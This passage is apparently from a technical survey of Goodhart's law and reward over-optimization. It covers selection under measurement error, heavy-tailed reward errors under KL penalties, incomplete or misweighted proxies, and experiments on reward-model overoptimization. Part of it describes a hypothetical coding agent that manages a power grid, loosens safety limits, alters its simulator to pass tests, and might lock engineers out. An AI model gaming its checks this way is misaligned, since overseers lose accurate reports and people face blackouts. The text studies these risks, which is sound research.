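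These figures are a warning, since most people would be delighted with a measure that had a correlation of 0.9 with what they wanted, but the figures can be far from the actual turning point. In the table's power-law case, the rule's limit is the top 30%, while the average value of the goal keeps rising until about the top 8%. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the limit is one option in 256, but the decline starts at around one in four million. If the error is normal, the average value of the goal never declines.

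The rule also assumes that the error is independent of the goal and has finite variance, and that the pool of options is fixed and choosing from it does not change them. To use the rule, one has to know the correlation, which means measuring the goal directly for at least a sample of options.

### What independence guarantees

Even with power-law error, the average goal value in the table never falls below its starting value of 0.50. Selection can't lower the average if the error is independent of the goal. An option passes the cut if its goal value plus its error reaches the cut. The error has the same distribution for every option, so an option with a higher goal value is always at least as likely to pass as one with a lower goal value. If p(g) is the chance that an option with goal value g passes, the survivors' average exceeds the pool's by Cov(G, p(G)) / E[p(G)], which can't be negative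 because p never falls as g rises.

Independent error can thus erase the gains from selection, but it can't make the result worse than the baseline unless the search itself uses up significant resources. There can be a turning point after which more selection gives worse results, but they only fall back toward the baseline. This is why the funder in the earlier example still did better than by choosing at random.

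The guarantee fails if large errors are more common among bad options. Suppose half the options are worth 10 and half are worth nothing. The measure scores good options either 1 too high or 1 too low, equally often. It scores most worthless options 0.08 too low, but one in 145 gets a score that is 12 too high. Both kinds of error average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between measure and goal is 0.98. Keeping every option that scores at least 10 raises the average value from 5 to 9.9, but keeping only those that score above 11.5 leaves only worthless ones.

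El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe an extreme version, the "infinite" case, in which the goal has no lower bound. The error again averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal is lowest. As selection gets stricter, the average goal value of the selected options falls without limit. Checking that the measure is unbiased and equally precise for good and bad options would not reveal the problem, because the measure meets both conditions.

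When the error depends on the goal, the thickness of its tail is no longer a reliable guide either. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur with low goal values, so strict selection drives the goal towards its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is thinner. They also show that if the goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising despite the dependence. If the error varies more and is strongly negatively correlated with the goal, selecting on the measure can lower the goal at every level of pressure. Jointly normal errors can therefore cause mis-optimization but not a turning point.

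Making a measure more accurate can even make it worse. In an example from Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the goal follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2. If the error is independent of the goal, stricter selection raises the goal without limit. Now suppose somebody removes the error for every option more than one standard deviation from the average, and leaves it in place for the ordinary ones. An ordinary option with a large error will now beat nearly every outstanding one, so strict selection yields only ordinary options. (The paper gives the limiting value of the goal as 0. It should be 1, because options at the top of the ordinary range need slightly less luck, but the point stands.)

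Dependent errors also arise when an algorithm changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users' tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The measure used to choose among 100,000 versions of the recommender underestimated this drift, but still had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The best version scored 56,539 for true satisfaction, while the version the measure ranked first scored 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example only suggestive, which is fair because they chose its assumptions to produce a feedback loop.

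How common such cases are is a matter of judgement. Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems support the second claim better. They show which assumptions lead to which outcome but not which assumptions hold in practice, and the outcome depends on extreme cases, where data are scarcest. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves "Goldilocks' Law", which is consistent with both views. Unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy will cause a catastrophe. Yet for any amount of information, some proxy improves on current performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The theorem shows that a useful level of pressure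 exists, but does not provide a way to find it.

### Heavy-tailed errors in AI training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's preferences and then train a language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Lambert notes that most implementations in 2026 also penalize the language model's KL divergence from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this training. KL divergence is the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is than the reference model to produce an output, averaged over the new model's outputs. Developers hope the penalty will keep the new model close to outputs that the reward model can score accurately.

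Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail if the reward is the true value plus a *heavy-tailed* error, meaning one whose tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In that case, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

A model can raise its average reward with little KL divergence from the original model by producing outputs with enormous scores, but only rarely. Suppose the chance that the original model's output scores above t is 1/t³. If a new model produces scores above 1,000 one time in 100, instead of one time in a billion, its average reward rises by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. It could gain the same 15 points by producing scores above a million one time in 100,000, at a divergence of only 0.0003. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the KL penalty would work, because producing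 scores above 1,000 one time in 100 would require a divergence of about 5,000.

If the true value is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can hardly change it, so the reward can go to infinity while the true value stays where it was. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". But if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit.

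One reader of an earlier essay by Thomas and Kwa, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, objected to the word "catastrophic", arguing that ending up no better than at the start isn't very bad and that an AI company might even find the result reassuring. Thomas and Kwa replied that they had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They added that a model no better aligned than before training would be a bad outcome for its developer, and that with a superintelligent model the starting point might itself be a catastrophe. The reader is right about the mathematics, though, because under independence the result can't be worse than the baseline.

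The proof shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to both keep growing, so the true value may still rise. They worry more about developers holding divergence at a fixed level, because a policy can then use more extreme exploits and stay at that level by giving worse answers elsewhere.

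They also tested two reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The models' scores looked roughly normally distributed in most tests, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for high-scoring strings of text and found none that would raise average reward much for a small KL divergence. Producing the best string 1% of the time would give a language model a KL divergence of over 13 but raise its average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

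Other experiments with reward models, however, had found turning points, which the theorem rules out if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on the true value. A critic of their earlier essay had made the same point using smiling faces. Smiles usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of lifelike dolls, and that failure doesn't resemble random noise. Kwa and colleagues agreed that this extremal mechanism is probably more important overall, but they had wanted to show that optimization can fail even without it.

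Later work uses a different penalty, *chi-squared divergence*, which depends on the square of the ratio between new and old probabilities. A proof by Laidlaw and colleagues, cited in the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, shows that if the proxy and the true reward are sufficiently correlated under the original policy, limiting this divergence also limits the gap between them. In the example above, making scores above 1,000 occur one time in 100 would take a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000, and the version with scores above a million would take 100 million. The penalty therefore rises rather than falls as exploits become rarer and more extreme. The drawback is that the new model can't become vastly more likely than the old one to do anything, good or bad, so the method is mainly useful if the original model is already capable.

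Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, proved a similar result for *Rényi divergences*, a family that includes KL divergence as a limiting case, as well as a close relative of chi-squared divergence. If a Rényi divergence of order greater than 1 is capped at any fixed value, the average reward can rise only by a bounded amount. The theorem covers many errors with tails thicker than exponential, but not power laws. They also showed that with best-of-n the reward grows no faster than a power of log n. Both results limit how far the reward can be inflated, but neither shows that the true value improves.

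Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on scores from a small reward model, and used a stronger reward model to stand in for the true value. Because ordinary reward models seem to be light-tailed, they made the tails heavier by raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10, which keeps the ranking of outputs the same. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's score then no longer rose consistently with the proxy reward. Higher-order Rényi penalties made the relationship steadier, and also helped when they attacked the reward model with adversarial text.

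## What happens to the things a target leaves out?

Many targets are accurate but still differ from the goal because they count only some of the things people value. A school can know its exam results exactly, for example, but they don't measure friendship, music or sleep.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives a simple model of such targets. The state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. The goal rises whenever one feature rises and the rest stay the same, but the proxy depends on only some of the features. All the features draw on a limited resource, such as money, time or attention, so increasing one eventually means reducing another. An optimizer starts from the present state and moves gradually through the states that the resource allows, until the proxy is as high as possible.

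Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and they want to maximize the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four features can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize revenue plus engagement.

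Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, which makes the goal 16. If the system shifts resources evenly toward revenue and engagement, the goal rises to a turning point of 20, when all four features are at 5. It falls back to 16, the break-even point, when revenue and engagement reach 7, and ends at about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1. Both points occur even though the target contains no measurement error.

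### Why the uncounted features run out

Diversity and well-being must end at their minimum. If diversity were still above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy, which doesn't count diversity. That would free some of the resource, which the optimizer could use to increase ad revenue and raise the proxy. The same argument applies to every uncounted feature, so the optimizer can finish only when all of them are at their lowest possible values.

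A reviewer of the paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, objected that the result follows largely from the assumptions. If giving something up always raises the proxy, the optimizer will of course give it up entirely. The objection is fair, and it also helps identify the exceptions. A factory judged on its output of nails won't let its workers starve, because hungry workers make fewer nails. It will look after their health until better health stops adding to output. The proof also needs a proxy that can always go higher. A factory that has clearly met a target of "at least 1,000 nails" has no reason to take resources from anything else to make more.

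Sometimes the best outcome leaves an uncounted feature at its minimum. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper that builds on this model, gives an example. Two features, x and y, can add up to at most 5, and the goal is to maximize x + 2y. A unit of y uses as much of the resource as a unit of x but adds twice as much to the goal, so the whole resource should go to y. A proxy that counts only y produces this result, with x at its minimum.

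The proof also applies when the proxy was never part of the goal. Suppose people care only about x but measure y, because the two have usually been correlated. If both draw on the same resource, maximizing y drives x to its minimum. This is one way a strong correlation can disappear once somebody relies on it.

### One target from four starting points

Neth's main example also has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can be negative. The goal is x + y, but the proxy is x alone, perhaps because nobody can measure beauty. The resource constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of a feature uses twice as much of the resource as the one before.

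The starting point (3, 3) uses 16 of the 20 units of resource, so the optimizer can raise happiness to 3.58 without changing beauty. This takes the goal from 6 to 6.58, close to the best possible value of about 6.64, where both features equal 3.32. The resource has then run out, and the optimizer can only raise happiness further by reducing beauty. The goal is back at 6 at (4, 2) and falls to about 4.25 at (4.25, 0), where the optimizer finishes. Each unit of beauty given up adds less happiness than the one before, and the last adds less than 0.08 units.

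The optimizer finishes at the same place wherever it starts, so whether the target did any good depends on the starting point. The table is based on the assumption that the optimizer reduces beauty only when it has to.

| Start (happiness, beauty) | Goal at the start | Highest goal on the way | Goal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 4) | 6 | 6.64 | 4.25 |
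| (4, 2) | 6 | 6 (at the start) | 4.25 |

Maximizing the proxy from (2, 2) first improves the result and then worsens it, but the result still ends slightly above the baseline. From (3, 3) or (2, 4), maximizing the proxy helps at first and then does harm. From (4, 2), it does harm immediately, so this case is mis-optimization as defined earlier, even though the goal, the proxy and the constraint are the same in every row.

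The difference between (2, 4) and (4, 2) is in what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call each feature's *sensitivity*, the gain in the goal per unit of resource spent on that feature. At (2, 4), happiness is scarce and takes little of the resource to increase, so its sensitivity is four times that of beauty. At (4, 2), the ratio is reversed. They proved that if a proxy includes the features with the highest sensitivity, and weights them as the goal does, small improvements in the proxy also improve the goal.

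This result holds only if the optimizer wastes nothing. The basic model allows an optimizer that gives up a great deal of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness, since the proxy still rises. If the designer has to plan for the worst such optimizer, the best policy is to switch the optimizer off immediately.

### When does the goal end up lower?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, provided the uncounted features can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy can make the goal as low as you like exactly when one condition holds. For every level of the goal, however low, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level must be *compact*, which here means that it has limits in all directions and includes its own edge. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is infeasible or bad. Sufficiently strong diminishing returns in every feature will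 normally satisfy this condition.

The happiness and beauty example meets the condition. Suppose beauty could go below zero without limit. Happiness could then rise by at most another 0.07, to 4.32, and an optimizer would give up any amount of beauty to get closer to that figure.

Neth makes two objections. One is that the condition is too weak to show that anything bad will happen, because the theorem requires features that can fall far enough, and real features may not. Someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off only because beauty can't fall below zero. If its lowest possible value were −1, the goal would end at about 3.29, below the baseline of 4.

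The other objection is that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every goal with a worst possible value. Rescaling the goal so that it always lies between 0 and 1 can preserve which states are better than which. Compactness then fails, but the optimizer's behavior doesn't change. Starting from (3, 3), the rescaled goal rises from 0.9975 to 0.9986 and then falls to 0.9859. The condition therefore can't be what causes the harm, because rescaling removes the condition and the harm still occurs.

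Neth proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state where the goal is as high as possible, at least one uncounted feature is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then can't lead to the best state.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some uncounted feature is above its minimum today, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

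Minimal Balance holds throughout the example, because the best state has plenty of beauty. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but fails at (2, 2). Neither condition requires knowing how much better one state is than another.

Actual Balance comes close to restating its conclusion. The earlier proof established that the uncounted feature will reach its minimum, and the condition adds that this would be worse than today. The condition is still useful because it replaces a hard question about measurement with one that people can often answer. Neth gives the example of a university department that judges its research by the number of papers it publishes. Its members may be unable to measure how significant a paper is, but most could say whether any number of worthless papers would make up for losing all the significant ones. If the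 answer is no, they can conclude that maximizing the count would leave the department's research worse than it is now.

### Two ways to measure the loss

Neth also defines two measures of the loss from optimizing a proxy. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best possible value of the goal minus its value when the proxy is at its maximum. In the example, this is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, wherever the optimizer starts. *Actual proxy loss* is the baseline minus that same value. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, from (2, 2).

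Neth uses ideal proxy loss to decide whether discovering the full goal is worthwhile. Discovering it beats maximizing the proxy if the effort uses up less than 2.4 in value. But people usually have other choices. For someone at (3, 3) who would otherwise do nothing, knowing the full goal is worth at most 0.64. For someone who would otherwise stop pursuing happiness at the turning point, it is worth only 0.06. Most of the 2.4 loss therefore comes from pushing an incomplete target all the way, and only a small part comes from its incompleteness.

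### Counting everything, but at the wrong rates

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a proxy that includes everything people value can still fail, because it can trade those things off at the wrong rates. They imagine an AI system that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. Even with accurate data on both, if it gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

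They proved that this can happen at any point on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which nobody can increase one feature without reducing another. Each such point is the maximum of some proxy that rises with every feature. Optimizing a complete proxy therefore leads to a point on the frontier, but it may be the one people like least.

How much the weights matter depends on the shape of the trade-off. Suppose the proxy in the happiness and beauty example becomes x + wy, where w is the weight on beauty and its correct value is 1.

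| Weight on beauty | Final state | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 |
| 0.1 | (4.18, 0.86) | 5.05 |
| 0.05 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |
| 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

Counting beauty at half its value removes over 90% of the loss, but counting it at a twentieth is no better than leaving it out. Half weight works this well only because each additional unit of happiness takes more of the resource than the last. If the constraint were a straight line, such as x + y ≤ 7, even giving beauty a weight of 0.99 would put the whole resource into happiness, which would be disastrous for anyone who needs some of each.

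Cross and colleagues also show that optimizing a proxy can lead to disaster even when the proxy is almost entirely accurate. In their railway example, two switches have four possible combinations of settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, with the last causing a crash. If a proxy matches people's values for the first three but gives the crash a score of 1, it is wrong about only one state, but full optimization will choose that state. They prove that when the possible states form a continuous range, a disastrous proxy exists at every level of accuracy short of perfection. Adding a very narrow spike to the true values at the worst state creates such a proxy.

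Such results show only that bad proxies exist. Cross and colleagues call the proxy with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect that, under a strict test of accuracy, the most natural proxies would be well aligned with what people want. Their model doesn't cover which proxies training tends to produce, so it can't be used to estimate the probability of a disaster.

### Does the world fit the model?

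All these results describe the state in which the optimizer finishes, not how long it takes to get there. Neth acknowledges this, quoting Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead", but thinks it would be foolish to rely on dying before the optimizer finishes. The department's number of papers might rise for decades before anybody was tempted to publish worthless ones. Saying anything about the speed of the decline would require assumptions about the route the optimizer takes, and the model includes almost none by design.

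The route matters even more when training stops short of the proxy's maximum. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy-gradient training, which gradually makes high-scoring outputs more likely. It considers a proxy whose only error is scoring a mediocre output too low. This error can help the system learn the best output, because less probability goes to the mediocre one. But if the two outputs have very similar features, the same error can keep the system from ever learning the best one. So the size or number of a proxy's errors may be a poor guide to the harm they do.

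The model also assumes that nothing changes unless the optimizer changes it. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that if a tree is growing, a system told to hold every uncounted feature constant would have to keep cutting it back. A competitor or regulator may also stop an uncounted feature from reaching its minimum, but a recession may move the world outside the range in which the proxy was useful.

Another reviewer rejected the set-up because it assumes an agent that can do almost anything, while AI systems in 2020 did specific and limited tasks that engineers could test. The objection is somewhat weaker now that developers have built general-purpose agents. The assumption still matters, because an optimizer can only reduce the features it can affect. A chess program's target, for example, leaves out nearly everything people care about, but the program does no harm to those things because it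 can't affect them.

### A clumsy agent and a capable one

The harm from an incomplete target therefore depends on how capable the optimizer is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes this dependence precise by modeling an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected score on a fixed proxy. The proxy scores outcomes and ignores how they come about.

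The paper compares two ways of acting without information about what people want. An *uninformed policy* is one chosen without knowing anything about the goal or the environment. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. An *uninformed reward* is a scoring rule that has nothing to do with the goal. A superintelligent robot that maximized one would rearrange the world to raise its score, and little that people value would probably survive.

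Suppose the robot has 1,000 possible policies. In 900 of them, it ends up on the floor and the rest of the world is unchanged, an outcome worth 1. Each of the other 100 leads to a different strange rearrangement of the world, worth 0. A policy chosen at random is therefore worth 0.9 on average. Now suppose each of the 101 possible outcomes gets a random score, and the robot pursues the one with the highest score. The floor outcome scores highest only one time in 101, so the expected value falls to about 0.01.

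Random errors did much less damage in the earlier examples of selection, where they could erase a gain but not push the result below the baseline. They do more damage here because the 900 harmless policies all share one score, so the robot is effectively choosing among 101 outcomes, 100 of which are bad.

The paper defines a catastrophe as an expected value below some threshold between these two levels. An agent that pursued the exact opposite of the goal could do even worse.

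It then examines how much information about the goal a proxy must contain to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold. The agent in effect goes down a list of outcomes, from the highest proxy score to the lowest, and takes the first one it can bring about. If it can achieve only one outcome in a million, it will typically go about a million places down the list. The designer must therefore fill a very long stretch at the top of the list with safe outcomes, not just the first place.

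By the theorem, the proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the goal. p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins. The first coin's probability of heads is the threshold, and the second's is the expected value of optimizing an uninformed reward, plus half a standard deviation. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least about 4 billion bits.

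Four billion bits is half a gigabyte, which is much less text than developers use to train a language model, although only the text that bears on what people value would count. The paper reaches a far larger figure, using the example of a coding agent that manages an electricity grid. The agent's proxy is based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. A capable agent could risk a catastrophic blackout by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which would reduce outages, and then altering the simulator to pass the tests. The paper suggests that describing one outcome in full might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

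This seems too pessimistic about D. In the paper, D reflects how hard it is to pick out *some* safe outcome, which is easier than describing a particular one in every detail. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to find one. The total becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or particular outcomes are extremely hard to achieve. Both may be true of a superintelligent agent in the real world, but nobody has measured either.

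The theorem also assumes that an agent can't learn anything about one outcome's value from another's, whereas real learning depends on similar outcomes having similar values. The paper therefore adds a version in which outcomes fall into classes, and an agent that knows the value of one member of a class knows the value of them all. It argues that this hardly lowers the requirement, but the argument assumes that an agent can bring about either every outcome in a class or none of them. This is implausible for broad classes. Engineers achieve "a day without a blackout" nearly every day, though nobody could make a grid produce one exact sequence of a million sensor readings. If there were only a few broad classes like that, p would be close to 1 and the requirement would shrink to a handful of bits. But human values don't divide outcomes so neatly, because a day without a blackout might also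 be a day on which the agent locked the engineers out. The true requirement probably lies somewhere in the very wide range between these extremes.

Two more conditions limit what the theorem covers. The designer must finalize the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, so the theorem doesn't apply if people correct the proxy as they go. The agent must also be maximizing the proxy. Developers usually stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters, which may not be maximizing anything. The paper leaves open whether such systems are safe.

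Its result about limited capability, Goldilocks' Law, starts from an agent that chooses at random among the best uninformed policies. The agent then shifts towards policies with higher proxy scores, but is penalized for moving away from random choice, as measured by KL divergence. A smaller penalty means more optimization pressure. If some of the starting policies are better than others, the agent can do better than at the start with some proxy of arbitrarily few bits and some nonzero amount of pressure.

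The proof builds such a proxy by adding a faint copy of the true reward to random noise. At very low pressure, the noise favours good and bad policies equally, so it cancels out on average and only the faint signal has any effect. In the robot example, with no penalty, the robot maximizes what is mostly noise, and the expected value falls from 0.9 to about 0.01. With the same proxy and a large enough penalty, the expected value rises above 0.9.

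The value rises only slightly, however. If the signal is a tenth as strong as the noise, the best amount of pressure adds only about 0.00025 to the value of 0.9, and doubling that pressure removes the gain. Halving the signal would cut the gain to about a quarter. The law guarantees that a poorly informed proxy can be safe and useful at the right level of pressure, but a designer would hardly notice the benefit here.

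## What do experiments show about the turning point?

To find a proxy's turning point, researchers have to keep measuring the goal while optimizing the proxy, because nobody can work it out from theory alone. This is expensive with human judges, since the differences are small and tracing a whole curve takes many judgments.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by replacing the humans with a model. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to score 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those preferences and serve as the proxies.

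Researchers optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. The gold model could score any answer with little compute, so they could track how well the answers met the goal throughout optimization.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge". Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado stirring up debris. The proxy gave the tornado answer 0.90 and the sponge answer 0.23, but the gold model gave them −0.34 and 0.48. Results for single questions were erratic, but the gold score averaged over many questions rose smoothly and then fell as the number of answers increased.

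### Two curves

Gao and colleagues measured optimization pressure as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one. With the original model's gold score set to zero, the gold score closely followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where log is the natural logarithm. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α reflects how quickly optimization helps at first, and β reflects how strongly later losses build up.

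The turning point is where the slope of the curve is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β − β log d for reinforcement learning. The break-even point is where the expression in brackets reaches zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Turning point | d = α/2β | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the turning point | α²/4β | βe^(α/β − 1) |
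| Break-even point | d = α/β | d = e^(α/β) |
| KL at break-even, relative to the turning point | 4 times | about 7.4 times |

(A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The next table shows the curve for α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic.

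| Answers drawn, n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

With best-of-n, drawing ten answers brings over four-fifths of the possible gain. Drawing 1,000 instead of 150 loses only 5% of that gain, so a developer needn't locate the peak exactly. Overshooting does little harm because each extra unit of KL divergence takes nearly three times as many draws. Reinforcement learning lacks this slowdown because each training step starts from the model the last step produced. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

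The turning point for reinforcement learning is also harder to predict, because it depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 and returns to zero at about 55. If the true value of β were 10% lower, the peak would be at 11.5, which is more than 50% higher. The same error would move the best-of-n peak by only 23%.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 draws. They then tested it on up to 60,000 draws, and it predicted the new gold scores well. This is better evidence than a close fit to data they had already seen, although the extra draws increased d by only about 30%. They had no comparable test of the reinforcement learning formula. They could fit it to the early part of a run and check it against the rest, but they had chosen it after seeing such runs. It also can't be right near the start, where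 its slope is infinite.

They interpreted the constants using Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms. The proxy score rose roughly in a straight line with d, and they attributed the gap between that line's slope and α to the regressional effect, which is caused by noise. Since normally distributed noise can't make the gold score fall, they attributed β mainly to extremal failures. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the shape of the curves and did not test the mechanisms separately. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial failures, and warned that the formulas might no longer hold once models were capable of them.

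### What moves the turning point?

As the proxy's number of parameters increased, β fell smoothly under both methods, so the gold score peaked later and at a higher value. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every size of proxy. This regularity let Gao and colleagues predict the highest gold score attainable with a proxy of a given size.

More training data also raised the gold score and reduced the later decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

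A larger language model did not reach the turning point sooner. Gao and colleagues optimized models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the proxy overestimated both by almost the same amount. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy faster. Because they tested only two sizes, they could not rule out a trend.

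Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Training settled at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence the gold score was no better than without the penalty. The proxy score was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

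Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain or do the same harm, so a developer can't take a safe KL limit from best-of-n and apply it to reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods by proxy score instead, the curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Their formula also predicts the effect of collecting new preferences during training. Suppose developers divide a run into k equal stretches and train a new proxy before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances of the stretches sum to d, the gold score becomes d(α − β log d + β log k), and the turning point comes at k times the distance. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they noted that it must fail for large enough k.

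### The same shape without a reward model

*Direct alignment algorithms* train a language model without a separate reward model. They adjust the model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Because there is no proxy score to push too high, one might expect over-optimization to disappear.

Direct alignment algorithms also have a turning point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using three of these algorithms, three model sizes and seven strengths of KL constraint. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people. For all three algorithms, quality rose and then fell as the constraint loosened. With loose constraints, models were often at their best after a quarter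 of the training data and got worse over the rest.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for a single hump than for either equation. *RePO* (2025) found that Gao's reinforcement-learning curve also fitted results from a method that never calculates KL divergence, when pressure was measured by how far the model separates preferred answers from rejected ones.

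The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to over-optimize almost at once. The largest, with 6.9 billion, was less prone to it and under one algorithm showed little or no decline. In direct alignment the language model also serves as the reward model, so a larger language model is also a larger proxy, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger proxies are less prone to over-optimization. The result therefore need not contradict their other finding, that the size of the language model hardly matters.

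Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with an example involving three possible answers. Two people disagree about which of the first two is better, and the third never appears in the data. A model that always gives the third answer satisfies the training objective as well as one that splits its answers evenly between the first two. Preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can shift probability towards answers that nobody has judged. The researchers saw this happen in a small simulated task.

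### How much pressure can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the turning point depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on the KL divergence.

The reasoning uses a simple model in which each possible answer's reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The best of n such draws is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average when n is large. A KL limit of K restricts the gain to √(2K) standard deviations, about the same as picking the best of e^K answers. The data separately limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Only a fraction p of these are relevant to any given prompt, and the data can't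 be used to find an answer better than the best of those.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL limit, K, should grow in line with log(pM). With a smaller K, developers leave some of the information in the data unused, and with a larger one they risk over-optimization. If there are 300,000 comparisons (M) and one answer in a thousand is relevant (p), log(pM) is 5.7, which corresponds to best-of-n with about 800 draws. Doubling the data adds only 0.7 to the limit, but that is enough to double the number of draws. Nobody knows p in practice, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a limit as data accumulate than for setting the first one.

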